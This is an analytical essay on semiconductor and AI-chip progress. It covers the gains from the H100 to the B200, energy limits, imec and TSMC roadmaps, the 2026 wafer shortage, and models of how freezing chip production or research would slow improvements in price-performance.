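A thousandfold gain in ten years means doubling every year. Without the first and third rows, the gain would have been about 31-fold, or 41% a year. Manufacturing alone accounts for only a 2.5-fold gain, or about 10% a year. That probably understates the contribution of smaller transistors, because they made the room the matrix units needed. Still, the gains in the first three rows are unlikely to be repeated in the next ten years.

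Gains from shrinking number formats have the hardest limit. A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values. Nvidia makes these numbers usable by storing a shared 8-bit scale for every 16 numbers, which raises the storage needed to about 4.5 bits per number. Nvidia reports accuracy within about 1% of the 8-bit format in many cases. But AI models might stop working well long before their numbers shrink to a single bit.

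Specialization has more room for improvement, but that room is limited. Ho and colleagues divide the H100's transistors by the number of 16-bit operations it performs per clock cycle and get about 148,000 transistors per operation. They guess that at least a third of the chip is devoted to these operations, or about 49,000 transistors per operation. A bare 16-bit multiplier needs perhaps 4,800. A designer who removed all the overhead could therefore gain about a factor of ten, but the chip would be useless for almost everything else.

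### From the H100 to the B200

The change from the H100 to the B200 shows how little a new chip can owe to smaller transistors. Nvidia made both on versions of the same 4nm-class process, and Smith (2024), in *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture and B200/B100 Accelerators Announced*, noted that for the first time in ages the company had no major new node to draw on. Even so, peak speed rose from 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second on the H100 to 9,000 trillion 4-bit operations on the B200, ignoring the feature that skips zeros. That 4.5-fold increase breaks down as follows:

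| Source | Factor |
|---|---|
| Major new process node | 1.00 |
| Two dies instead of one | 2.00 |
| More speed per die at the same precision | 1.14 |
| 4-bit instead of 8-bit numbers | 2.00 |
| Total | 4.55 |

Only the 14% gain per die comes from using silicon better at the same precision, and each die also has 30% more transistors. Developers who still need 8-bit numbers, as many do for training, get a 2.3-fold gain instead of a 4.5-fold one.

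Power rose from 700 watts for the H100 to 1,000 watts for the B200, which performs about 1.6 times as many operations per joule at equal precision. Nvidia also announced a 700-watt version, the B100, which is nearly 80% faster than the H100 at the same power. The B200 uses 43% more power than the B100 but is just under 30% faster. Raising the limit to 1,200 watts adds only 11% more speed, according to figures Lockwood collected. This is partly because a chip needs a higher voltage to run faster, and power grows with the voltage squared, so two dies running slowly can be more efficient than one running fast.

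Performance per dollar nearly doubled with the first Blackwell systems, but better technology explains only part of the gain. Each Blackwell chip contains two dies that are each only slightly faster than the H100's, so Nvidia must have charged much less than twice the H100's price and made less profit per die.

### The physical limits

Physics sets a minimum on the energy of computation. According to Landauer's principle, which the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer proposed in 1961, erasing one bit of information releases heat of at least

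E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature. At room temperature, 300 kelvin, this comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. (Ho and colleagues print 4 × 10⁻²¹, which is kT without the ln 2, but the difference is small compared with the uncertainty in their other figures.) Switching a logic gate in a modern chip takes at least 10⁻¹⁶ joules, about 35,000 times the minimum.

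Practical chips can't get close to Landauer's bound. At such low energies random heat would flip bits constantly, and reliable storage probably requires 10 to 100 times as much energy. A chip also has to charge the wires between its transistors. Ho and colleagues estimate the lowest achievable energy for one 4-bit operation by adding these two costs:

energy per operation = Q × N + c × L × N × V²

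The first term covers the transistors and the second the wires. They allow a wide range for each quantity:

| Quantity | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Q, energy per transistor switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ J | 10⁻¹⁸ J |
| N, switches (and wires charged) per operation | 30 | 3,000 |
| c, capacitance per meter of wire | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ F | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ F |
| L, average wire length | 12.5 nm | 190 nm |
| V, supply voltage | 0.1 V | 0.6 V |

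The low value of N is based on a 4-bit multiplier with about 300 transistors, a tenth of which switch at a time. With the middle value of every range (on a logarithmic scale), the transistors and the wires each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation, which allows about 9 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. When Ho and colleagues draw random values from all the ranges, the geometric mean is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, and one standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction.

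They convert this into 207 times the efficiency of the H100. The B200 is already 1.6 times as efficient as the H100, which leaves room for about a 130-fold gain. But the conversion assumes that a 16-bit operation needs 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. On the B200, 4-bit operations are only four times as fast as 16-bit ones, so a direct comparison at 4 bits leaves room for about a 500-fold gain. If efficiency doubled every 2.7 years, the rate that Ho and colleagues report for GPUs at 32-bit precision, a 130-fold gain would take 19 years.

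Voltage is one of the hardest parts of the estimate. The theoretical minimum for a working transistor is 36 millivolts, but studies of real circuits find that energy use is lowest at around 0.2 volts, because below that leakage wastes more energy than the lower voltage saves. Other researchers argue that practical chips need 0.5 volts to deliver enough current. Since switching energy is proportional to V², going from 0.7 volts to 0.2 would cut it by a factor of 12, but going to 0.5 would cut it only by a factor of two.

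The limit applies only to conventional digital (CMOS) chips. Ho and colleagues leave out analog chips, computing with light, computing inside memory, and circuits that recover the energy stored in their transistors instead of losing it as heat. Any of these might do better, but none is close to replacing CMOS.

Energy efficiency also eventually limits how far the cost of computing can fall. Running an H100 at full power for five years costs about $3,000 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with a purchase price of about $30,000 in 2023. If chips became free but no more efficient, the total cost of a calculation would fall only 11-fold. The usual measure of price-performance excludes electricity, so it would not reflect this limit.

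### From the laboratory to the fab

Fundamental changes in chipmaking take a decade or more to reach buyers. Researchers at UC Berkeley demonstrated FinFETs in the late 1990s, and Intel started selling chips that used them in 2012. EUV took more than 30 years to get from the first experimental patterns in the mid-1980s to the first phone processors made with it in 2019.

The last stages are much shorter. Intel and ASML finished assembling the first commercial High-NA machine in 2024, and Intel shipped products about two years later. LaPedus reports that chip companies introduce a new process every 24 to 36 months, whereas they used to do so every 18 to 24 months. Engineers need about 18 months to turn a detailed description of a new chip's circuits into a working chip, according to *Defying Moore*.

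How long chips would keep improving therefore depends on which work stopped. If every company halted all chip development at once, the only new products would be those already close to production, and these would run out within about two years. If governments ended only laboratory research and let companies develop what is already known, improvements could continue for ten years or more. For example, most fabs have yet to use High-NA in production. Engineers could roughly double density by stacking CMOS's two kinds of transistor on top of each other, and memory makers are working on 3D DRAM, which builds memory cells in many layers on one die. These ideas still need years of expensive engineering, but they no longer depend on a new discovery.

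## Forecasts of hardware progress without a slowdown

To judge how a slowdown would affect hardware, we need an estimate of where hardware would be without one in, say, 2036. People have made such forecasts for decades, and they have often announced the end of Moore's law too early or expected new generations of chips too soon.

### Predicted endings and missed dates

For many years chip companies jointly published a roadmap of what their factories would need to achieve and by when. In the 2015 edition, they concluded that by 2021 it would no longer pay to make transistors smaller, according to Physics Today's *Transistors may stop shrinking in five years* (2016). MIT Technology Review's *Chip Makers Admit Transistors Are About to Stop Shrinking* (2016) described this as the industry's recognition that Moore's law was "about to die". Eight months later, Merritt (2017), in *Roadmap Says CMOS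 Ends ~2024*, reported that engineers working on the roadmap's successor expected traditional scaling to end around 2024.

TSMC has introduced two denser processes since 2021, so shrinking did not stop when forecast. One reason is that it had gone more slowly than expected, which left room to continue. ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2.0* (2015) forecast that the half-pitch for processors, which is half the distance between the centers of neighboring wires, would fall to 10 nanometers in 2021 and 6 in 2024, and then stay there. In *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026), imec gives a full pitch of 22 nanometers for today's 2nm process, a half-pitch of 11. It expects a half-pitch of 6 to 8 nanometers only around 2038.

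The 2017 forecast has proved more accurate. It was largely about cost, and the engineers expected smaller features to keep making each die cheaper until 2024. By one estimate, transistors made with TSMC's 3nm process, which arrived in 2023, were barely cheaper than those made with its 5nm process.

The new roadmap, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), has slipped too. *The pace of progress, 4 years later* found that the IRDS used to forecast an 8nm half-pitch in 2028 but now forecasts it in 2033. After about four years of work, the target was slightly further away than before. The IRDS suggests that engineers have less need for finer wires because they are finding other ways to fit more onto a chip, such as moving the power wires to the back. This can't fully explain the delay, because density itself has fallen below its old trend.

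Imec's own roadmap shows the same pattern. Imec names future processes in angstroms (tenths of a nanometer), so the sequence runs from N2 (2nm) to A14, A10 and then A7. As with today's node names, the numbers are not actual measurements. The earlier dates below, from about 2022, come from Tom's Hardware's *Imec Presents Sub-1nm Process and Transistor Roadmap Until 2036* and from Bits&Chips.

| Process | Earlier roadmap | 2026 roadmap | Delay |
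|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 2024 | 2026 | 2 years |
| A7 | 2030 | 2033 | 3 years |
| A2 | 2036 | about 2041 | 5 years |

Imec used to allow 12 years for the six steps from N2 to A2 and now allows 15. Over roughly four years, it delayed its target date for A2 by five years. Some of the current dates will probably slip again.

### What the industry plans now

TSMC's published plans run to 2029. TSMC (2026) intends to start production of A14, its next major process after 2nm, in 2028. In 2029 it plans to add A13, a version of A14 that takes up 6% less area, and A12, which moves the power wires to the back of the chip. Another process, A16, has slipped to 2027, and TSMC has no plans to use High-NA machines through 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026).

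Chip packages will grow much faster than transistor density. TSMC now makes packages 5.5 times as large as the biggest area it can print in one exposure, and plans to reach 14 times that area in 2028 and 40 times in 2029. The 2028 version could hold about ten large compute dies and 20 stacks of high-bandwidth memory, compared with two dies and eight stacks in Nvidia's Blackwell. This will make individual products far more powerful, but computation per dollar should rise much less.

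Imec's roadmap extends further and is detailed enough to calculate a growth rate. Designers build logic circuits from small standard blocks called cells. The height of a cell times the spacing between transistor gates is a rough measure of the area that logic needs. The dimensions and dates below come from *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* (Tom's Hardware), and the last column is calculated from them.

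| Process | Year | Gate spacing | Cell height | Logic density (N2 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 2026 | 48 nm | 132 nm | 1.00 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 nm | 115 nm | 1.22 |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 nm | 98 nm | 1.54 |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 nm | 80 nm | 1.89 |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 nm | 64 nm | 2.36 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 nm | 50 nm | 3.25 |

The institute whose job is to plan the continuation of Moore's law expects logic density to grow about 3.25-fold in 12 years, or 10% a year. If density still doubled every 2.5 years, it would grow 28-fold, so the expected pace is about a third of the old one (on a logarithmic scale). The calculation covers only logic, not memory or packaging, and real chips may do somewhat better or worse.

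From A7 onward, the plan probably also depends on stacking the two kinds of CMOS transistor on top of each other. An older analyst forecast by SemiWiki put the arrival of stacked transistors around 2029, but imec now expects them around 2033. IRDS's *Lithography & Patterning* (2023) identifies a serious obstacle. Stacking adds critical layers, and a defect in any of them can spoil the chip, so the defect rate per layer would have to fall roughly tenfold with every process. The report describes this as many times faster than current progress. If A7 slipped past 2036, logic density would have grown only about 1.5-fold in ten years.

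Lithography machines are less likely to delay density gains before 2036. ASML expects chipmakers to need Hyper-NA, the successor to High-NA, around the second half of the 2030s, according to Wccftech's *The Future Of EUV*. Hyper-NA probably wouldn't beat printing a layer in several exposures on existing machines, according to the IRDS, but imec's roadmap seems to require it only at A3.

The number of machines is a more immediate problem. In July, ASML (2026) said that it could make about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026. It planned to raise that by 30% for 2027 and was looking into another 30% increase for 2028, to about 110. In October, the company said that its planned capacity would fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028 (Nordqvist, 2026, *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*).

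Demand is booming while the technology improves slowly. Wong, Koch and Chiang (2026), in *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials*, call this "an odd time in the chipmaking industry", in which massive research efforts yield small gains.

### How a 2025 forecast has held up

The roadmaps concern the quality of chips. One of the most detailed public forecasts of their quantity accompanied the AI 2027 scenario in April 2025. It projected that the world would make AI chips equivalent to 11 million H100s in 2025, 25 million in 2026 and 60 million in 2027, which implies that compute output grows 2.2× to 2.4× a year. Epoch AI estimates that the actual trend since 2024 has been 2.5× a year, so the forecast has been close but slightly too low so far.

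The spending forecast also looks roughly right. It predicted that companies would spend $600 billion on AI data centers in 2026, and five large American companies alone plan to invest almost $700 billion this year, most of it in AI. The power forecast is harder to check. It was 15 gigawatts for 2025, while estimates for the start of 2026 range from over 10 gigawatts for the chips that Epoch AI tracks to about 30 gigawatts for all AI data centers.

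This is a fairly easy test, since it covers less than two years of a trend that was already under way. The forecast was much less accurate about what would limit production. It considered it "very unlikely" that the supply of processed wafers would hold back AI chips within three years, and predicted that advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory would be the limits. AI chips had used at most 3% of TSMC's 5nm and 3nm production in 2023, and some of those lines were running at only 70% of capacity. Within a year, wafer supply had become one of the tightest constraints.

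### The shortage of 2026

The main obstacle to building AI compute was advanced packaging in 2023 and electricity for data centers in 2024 and 2025. By the spring of 2026 it was the chips themselves, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the American think tank CNAS.

Wafers ran short even though AI used only about 12% of advanced logic production in 2025. AI companies had increased their supply by outbidding phone makers and other customers for production slots. But the newest AI chips, including Nvidia's Vera Rubin and Google's latest TPU, need TSMC's 3nm process. TSMC's 3nm lines ran at about 70% of capacity in early 2025 and at 100% or more by the end of the year, as the company postponed maintenance to keep machines running. TSMC also reserves some capacity for customers that have long placed steady orders, such as Apple, even when AI companies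 might pay more. It reportedly turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for extra capacity.

TSMC could not respond quickly because a new fab takes two to four years to build, and it had not started enough of them. Both TSMC and the large memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even though ChatGPT had set off the AI boom by then. CNAS traces this caution to the aftermath of the pandemic. Customers who feared shortages had ordered the same chips twice, and manufacturers who believed the orders ended up with expensive factories they couldn't fill. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, has said he is "very nervous" about whether AI demand is real.

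The shortage has interrupted the usual fall in the price of older chips as better ones arrive. Renting an H100, a chip from 2023, cost more in the spring of 2026 than it had several years earlier. Scarcity can therefore cancel out the benefit of technical progress for buyers, at least temporarily.

CNAS expected tight supply through at least the end of 2026, and Wei said in April that supply would not meet demand until 2027. Even that date now looks optimistic, because customers have already booked TSMC's 2nm capacity through 2028 and ASML's October announcement suggests that fabs will be short of machines in 2027 and 2028. An analyst quoted by LaPedus estimates that TSMC could get 38 EUV machines next year, compared with the 45 or so it wants. The same analyst reports expectations that TSMC's yearly investment will rise from under $60 billion in 2026 to $100 billion in 2028, but much of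 that money will buy capacity that starts producing around the end of the decade.

### Why growth should slow anyway

Compute output can't keep growing 2.5× a year for long, even if governments don't restrict it. In the last quarter of 2025, buyers were spending about $240 billion a year on AI chips. If this spending kept growing 1.7× a year, it would reach about $48 trillion a year by the end of 2035, or around two-fifths of the world's current annual economic output.

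The computing power of the largest systems for training AI models has grown about 3.55× a year. According to one analysis on an online forum, once companies stop spending more on each system, its computing power can grow only as fast as price-performance, which the author puts at 1.4× a year. That is nearly four times slower on a logarithmic scale. The analysis assumes that spending levels off at about $140 billion per system around 2028 and that AI makes no transformative advances before 2045. The author doesn't particularly expect this scenario but can't rule it out.

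A reply to the analysis estimates growth from chip production instead of budgets. It multiplies the annual growth in three quantities: computation per square millimeter of silicon, the area of silicon that factories produce, and the share of that area that goes into the largest system. For the next few years, that gives 1.35 × 1.65 × 1.5, or about 3.3× a year. Later, when the share can't rise any further and factories limit production, the respondent expects 1.2 × 1.3, or about 1.56× a year. The original author came to think that spending on each system might still grow by about 1.1× a year, which, with price-performance improving 1.4× a year, gives a similar 1.54×.

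Much depends on the estimate of 1.4× a year for price-performance. The respondent attributes the recent 1.35× annual growth in computation per square millimeter mostly to transistor density (about 1.25× a year), with chip design adding about 1.1×. Density growth would fall to 1.1× or 1.2× a year under conventional methods. The respondent nevertheless settles on 1.25× for computation per square millimeter, to allow for new methods, and adds 1.1× a year from cheaper silicon, for a total of roughly 1.4×.

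That last step seems optimistic. It includes a one-time fourfold gain from lower profits at Nvidia, which would require the company's gross margin to fall from about 75% to zero, and chips are only part of a data center's cost. The estimate also assumes manufacturing costs per unit of area fall by 5% a year, but by one estimate a 3nm wafer costs about 24% more than a 5nm one. Another participant objected that density has improved at 1.25× a year only because research budgets kept growing, so density improvements would also slow if chip sales leveled off.

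The faster rates that Epoch AI and Del Sozzo and colleagues measured are of little use for forecasting, because both resulted in large part from particular changes in Nvidia's chips that may not recur.

Europe 2031, a scenario about Europe's place in AI, forecasts that compute growth will be limited by EUV machines rather than money. Annual growth in the world's compute stock would fall from 3.4× in the past to about 2.2× now and 1.25× by 2031. The stock would rise from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 by 2031. The forecast checks this total against chipmaking capacity, assuming that fabs will have about 700 EUV machines by 2031. Those machines could in theory make 780 to 870 gigawatts of AI chips between 2026 and 2031. If half of that capacity went to AI, they would make 390 to 430 gigawatts, a little more than the forecast needs.

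Because this forecast measures compute in gigawatts, its growth rates leave out gains in efficiency. In AI 2027's figures, the power needed per H100-equivalent falls from 1.3 kilowatts in 2023 to 0.55 in 2027, so each watt supports about 1.24× as much computing every year. If that efficiency trend continued, the stock of compute would still be growing about 1.55× a year in 2031. The growth rate from the forum discussion is almost the same, but partly by luck, since it describes single training systems rather than all the world's chips.

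### Whether AI will speed up chip research

These forecasts mostly leave out the possibility that AI will improve chips faster than people can. The forum estimates exclude it by assumption. AI 2027, which predicts that AI will automate much of AI research by 2027, allows only a small effect on hardware, partly because it expects AI companies to use their automated researchers for other work. The effect raises its forecast for the average chip made in 2027 from 2.2 to 2.4 times as much computation per unit of area as an H100.

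The case for a larger effect is strongest in chip design, which engineers do on computers. When Nvidia moves to a new manufacturing process, it must redraw its library of standard cells. Nvidia's Bill Dally said in 2026 that this used to take eight people about ten months. An AI tool now does it overnight on one GPU, and its cells match or beat the human designs on size, power and speed. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, expects AI to cut the time to design a whole chip from about 18 months to weeks. If he is right, designers could make specialized chips for many more purposes, and each chip could suit the AI models in use when it comes out, rather than those of two years earlier.

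But design seems to contribute the smaller part of the gains. Suppose better design improves chips by 1.1× a year and higher density improves them by 1.25×, as in the forum estimate. If AI doubled the pace of design progress without affecting density, total growth would rise from about 1.38× a year to 1.51×. If density grew only 1.1× a year, as imec's roadmap implies, the same help from AI would raise growth from 1.21× to 1.33×. In either case, AI would multiply the total gain over ten years by 2.6, which is substantial but not an explosion in hardware progress.

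To speed up density gains as well, AI would have to improve manufacturing, where much of the work is physical. Fabs develop their recipes by varying process settings, making test structures and measuring them, as a former imec employee explains in a comment on *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation*. AI might choose better experiments or replace some with simulations, but engineers would still have to run wafers through the machines to check whether defects were rare enough. Chipmakers would then need to build or refit a fab. Even if AI produced a complete recipe for a better process in 2028, a new fab might not make chips with it until sometime between 2030 and 2032.

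These delays would postpone the effect of AI more than prevent it. Ten years is long enough for two or three rounds of fab construction, and very capable AI might shorten construction, for example by managing suppliers better or directing robots. I would therefore widen the forecast upward to allow for AI-accelerated research, especially after about 2030. A slowdown would remove this possible speedup if governments prevented companies from developing the AI needed for it.

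### A range for 2036

Three growth rates cover most forecasts of computation per dollar. The factors below show growth from 2026 to 2036, excluding any large effect of AI on chip research.

| Growth per year | What could produce it | Gain in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1× | Density follows imec's roadmap, and rising wafer prices cancel the gains from better design | 2.6× |
| 1.2× | Density and design each add about 1.1×, and wafer prices stay flat | 6× |
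| 1.4× | Price-performance keeps improving at close to its recent pace | 29× |

The low rate is not especially pessimistic. If wafer prices rose 24% with each new process, and a new process came every two and a half years, they would rise about 9% a year and offset nearly all the gains from better design. The long-run record supports a higher rate. Price-performance at 32-bit precision has improved by about 30% a year, even as engineers lost several sources of progress and found others, and that rate would give a 14-fold gain. Lower profit margins could also close some of the gap, since halving prices once would turn the sixfold gain into a twelvefold one. A gain of 6 to 14 times therefore seems more likely than either end of the table.

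Total compute output would grow faster than computation per dollar, because spending will probably keep rising for a while. If spending rose by only 10% a year, annual output in 2036 would be about 7, 16 or 75 times today's, depending on the case. The range also limits how much a slowdown could reduce computation per dollar. If all progress stopped in 2026, a dollar in 2036 would buy about 40% of the computation forecast in the low case and only 3% of that forecast in the high case.

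## Whether time, research or production drives progress

The forecasts in the previous section mostly extend past growth rates. A slowdown would change the conditions behind those rates, so its effect depends on what makes chips improve. Progress that came with time alone would continue unaffected, but if chips improve because companies make more of them or pay for research, cutting production or research would slow it.

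### Two laws that usually agree

Economists often describe falling costs with one of two formulas. In the first, a general form of Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each year:

cost = c₀ × e^(−mt)

Here c₀ is today's cost, t is the number of years from today, and m is the rate of improvement. The formula does not depend on what companies or governments do.

The second is Wright's law, which the American aviation engineer Theodore Wright proposed for airplanes in 1936. Cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles:

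cost = c₀ × (Q/Q₀)^(−b)

Q is the number of units ever made, Q₀ is that number today, and b measures how strongly cost responds to Q. Wright found that each doubling of Q cut the cost of an airplane by about 20%, which corresponds to a b of about 0.32. The usual explanation is that workers and managers find better methods as they gain experience. But the fall in cost may also come from other things that grow along with cumulative production, such as investment and research.

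The formulas give very different answers about a slowdown, yet data from normal times can hardly tell them apart. Suppose that production has grown exponentially at rate g for a long time. Cumulative production then grows at the same rate, so Q = Q₀ × e^(gt). Substituting this into Wright's law gives

cost = c₀ × e^(−bgt)

which is the first formula with m = bg. Whichever law is true, cost falls along the same curve. The two predict different costs only when production stops growing at a steady rate, and an interruption would be the clearest case.

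### Ten years of frozen output

Recent data on AI chips show how much depends on the choice of law. Output has grown about 2.5× a year and price-performance about 1.49×, so g = ln 2.5 ≈ 0.92 and m = ln 1.49 ≈ 0.40. If production causes all the improvement, then b = m/g ≈ 0.44, and each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost of computation by 26%.

Suppose governments freeze output at its current level. After a long period of growth at rate g, cumulative production equals 1/g years of output at the current rate, or about 13 months here. After t years of constant output, it has therefore grown by a factor of 1 + gt. If production drives progress, price-performance, the inverse of cost, has grown by a factor of (1 + gt)^b. If time alone drives progress, price-performance has grown by a factor of e^(mt) regardless of the freeze.

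| Years of frozen output | Gain if production drives progress | Gain if time drives progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3× | 1.5× |
| 2 | 1.6× | 2.2× |
| 5 | 2.1× | 7.3× |
| 10 | 2.7× | 54× |

The gains in the middle column shrink because cumulative production takes longer to double each time. It doubled every nine months while output was growing, but after the freeze the first doubling takes 13 months, the second 26 and the third 52. By the tenth year, price-performance is improving by less than 4% a year.

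The two columns are extremes, and the true answer for a freeze of this kind probably lies between them. The upper extreme is also too high because price-performance probably won't keep growing 49% a year, even without a slowdown. At the long-run rate of 30%, the ten-year range would be 1.9× to 14×.

The lower extreme depends on what governments freeze. If they held output to last year's total instead of the higher rate at the end of the year, the gain would be 2.3×. If they froze spending instead of output, buyers could afford more computing power as prices fell, so production would keep rising. Wright's law would then give 4.1× in ten years.

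The result also depends on which chips are counted. Engineers learn from making phone processors too, and the output of all advanced chips grows more slowly than that of AI chips. If this output doubles every two years, freezing it is a milder interruption, and the formula gives 5.6× in ten years. But to explain the recent gains in price-performance, each doubling would have to cut costs by 55%, far more than Wright's 20%. Production of all advanced chips is therefore unlikely to explain all of the progress.

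### Testing the laws on other technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) made the largest comparison of the two laws, in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*. They collected yearly costs and production for 62 technologies, from beer and aluminum to transistors and memory chips, over periods of 10 to 39 years. For each technology, they fitted six formulas to the data up to some year and measured the error in each formula's predictions of later costs. The formulas were Moore's law, Wright's law, Wright's law with a one-year lag, a law in which cost depends only on annual output, and two combinations.

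Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, and Moore's law was almost as accurate. The choice of technology affected forecast accuracy about ten times as much as the choice of law. Forecasts based on annual output alone were worse over short periods, which suggests that companies learn from experience as well as benefiting from scale. A formula that combined time with cumulative production fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it.

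They also explain that the result was so close because production grew roughly exponentially for almost every technology. The measured b was close to m/g, as the derivation above predicts. Production seldom fell much, so the data contained few of the interruptions that could distinguish the laws. A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found that when one law predicted costs that were too high or too low, the other usually erred in the same direction by a similar amount.

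The time law still forecasts well in ordinary conditions. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, modeled the yearly change in cost as a steady decline plus random shocks. Across 53 technologies, this model described well how forecast errors grow with time. But if costs have always fallen while production rose, a formula can predict costs from the date alone and still not show what would happen to them if a slowdown held production down.

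The history of computing gives some evidence that time alone doesn't drive progress. The computing power a dollar buys has grown at very uneven rates over the decades, and for CPUs it grew only slightly between 2015 and 2022. Something besides time must have affected the rate, but that could have been physical limits rather than production or research. Nagy and colleagues note that information technologies have improved faster than exponentially over long periods, and suspect that Wright's law would outperform Moore's more clearly if the data covered more years.

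### Which causes which

Wright's law assumes that making more of something lowers its cost. But people also buy more of something when it gets cheaper, so falling costs could cause production to rise. Nordhaus made this objection to Wright's law in 2014, and Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, restate his model. Suppose that cost would fall at rate a even without any learning from production, and that demand would grow at rate d even if prices stayed the same. Each 1% fall in price raises sales by ε percent. A researcher who compares cost with cumulative production will then measure

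measured b = (a + b × d) / (a × ε + d)

where the b on the right is the true effect of production.

AI chips show how misleading this could be. Suppose production has no effect, so the true b is zero, and price-performance rises 1.49× a year for other reasons. Suppose also that ε is 1, so buyers spend the same amount whatever the price, and that spending grows about 1.68× a year for unrelated reasons. Output then grows 2.5× a year, and the formula gives a measured b of 0.44, the same value as in the frozen-output example. The recent growth rates of AI chips therefore can't show that production matters.

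Adding a time trend to the analysis usually doesn't show whether time or production drives the fall in cost. Cumulative production grows so smoothly that its logarithm is nearly a straight line in time, so a statistical model can't separate their effects. Lafond and colleagues cite several studies in which the estimated effect of experience shrank sharply or became unstable once a time trend was included.

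They looked for a case where demand didn't depend on price and production didn't grow smoothly, and found one in American military production during the Second World War. US defense spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, then orders leveled off and fell. The needs of the battlefield largely determined what the armed forces bought. In 1940 the government's criteria for placing contracts included price. By March 1942 there were only three criteria. Speed of delivery came first, and price had been dropped. In 1943 a War Department review board wrote that "the criterion is not low costs but victory".

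One of the products was an armored car, the M-20, which Ford began making in May 1943. Production peaked at 400 a month that September and had dropped sharply by the following spring. The labor needed for each car still kept falling as the total number built grew, roughly as Wright's law predicts, because cumulative production rises even when monthly production falls.

Across three sets of data, Lafond and colleagues estimated how much of the fall in cost came from experience with each product and how much from a time trend common to all products:

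| Data | Fall in cost per month | Effect of doubling experience | Share due to time trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor per unit, 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 6.6% | −14% | 33% |
| Unit cost, 523 products | 0.8% | −4% | 60% |
| Contract prices, 7 branches of the War Department | 0.8% | −7% | 54% |

They conclude that experience and other causes contributed about equally to falling costs. Experience therefore seems to lower costs, which answers part of Nordhaus's objection. Its effect was largest on labor, especially in aircraft factories, and much smaller on total cost.

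The war was an imperfect experiment because a contractor who cut costs could hope for further orders, so demand depended partly on cost. In the contract data, the estimated effect of experience disappeared when each branch could have its own time trend, although the estimates were too imprecise to rule it out. Studies of individual factories also conflict. At the Boeing plant that made B-17 bombers, productivity stopped improving when production slowed, which Wright's law doesn't predict. Better data on the yards that built Liberty cargo ships showed that much of the apparent learning came from new equipment.

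If the wartime split applied to AI chips, price-performance would rise about 7× to 16× over ten years of frozen output, depending on which of the three shares we use. An equal split gives 12×. The 7× to 16× range is more plausible than 2.7× to 54×, but it may be too optimistic for a slowdown.

A maker of armored cars kept getting better steel and machine tools from outside the company, whatever happened to its orders. Military research was also growing fast, and Lafond and colleagues had no monthly data to separate its effect from that of time. For AI chips, much of the outside progress comes from the rest of the chip industry. If governments restricted only AI chips, phone makers would still pay for better manufacturing processes. If they restricted all advanced chips, or the research behind them, most of the apparent time trend could stop too.

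Wartime factories also mostly made large numbers of fixed designs, whereas much of the progress in chips comes from replacing designs and processes. Experience with one generation of chips may not carry over well to the next. Lafond and colleagues cite a 1994 study by Irwin and Klenow, who found that it carried over in only two of the seven kinds of memory chip they studied. If so, making more chips on an existing process would mainly help a fab waste fewer of them, and developing the next process would require research.

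### How much research progress takes

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the density of chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They estimated how many researchers the industry could hire by dividing the total research spending of the main chipmakers and equipment suppliers by the average pay of college graduates. This estimate grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or about 7% a year, while chip density kept growing at about 35% a year.

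The figure of 18 depends on whose research counts. In their 2017 working paper, Bloom and colleagues tried narrower and broader definitions and found that research across the industry had grown between 8-fold and 26-fold. At Intel and AMD alone, it had grown about 350-fold, because both companies were tiny in 1971. By every measure, the industry needed much more research to keep up the same pace.

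They describe this with the formula

growth rate of density = α × A^(−β) × S

where A is density, S is the number of researchers, α is a constant, and β measures how much harder progress gets as density rises. For chips, β is about 0.2, which is low. For American productivity as a whole it is 3.4. A given improvement in density therefore makes further progress only slightly harder, but density has improved so much that the effect has added up.

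The formula also implies that if the number of researchers stays constant from now on, density will grow by a factor of (1 + βrt)^(1/β) over t years, where r is density's current growth rate. The table below uses β = 0.2 and r = 0.35.

| Research effort for the next ten years | Gain in density |
|---|---|
| Keeps growing about 7% a year | 33× |
| Stays at today's level | 14× |
| Drops by half and stays there | 4.5× |
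| Stops | None |

Density now grows more slowly than 35% a year, so the comparison between the rows is more useful than the figures themselves. Freezing research slows progress much less than freezing production did in the earlier example, even though the two formulas have the same form. Under the research formula, density depends on cumulative research effort in the same way that cost depends on cumulative production under Wright's law, with an exponent of about 5 instead of 0.44. Freezing research has a smaller effect because research has grown by only 7% a year, while the output of AI chips has grown by 150%.

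Halving research might slow progress somewhat less than the table shows. Teams working on the same problem partly duplicate each other's work, and companies cutting staff would presumably keep their best people. Bloom and colleagues allow for this in one check by assuming that doubling the number of researchers raises the output of ideas by only 68%. Under that assumption, halving research would still allow a gain of about 6× in ten years.

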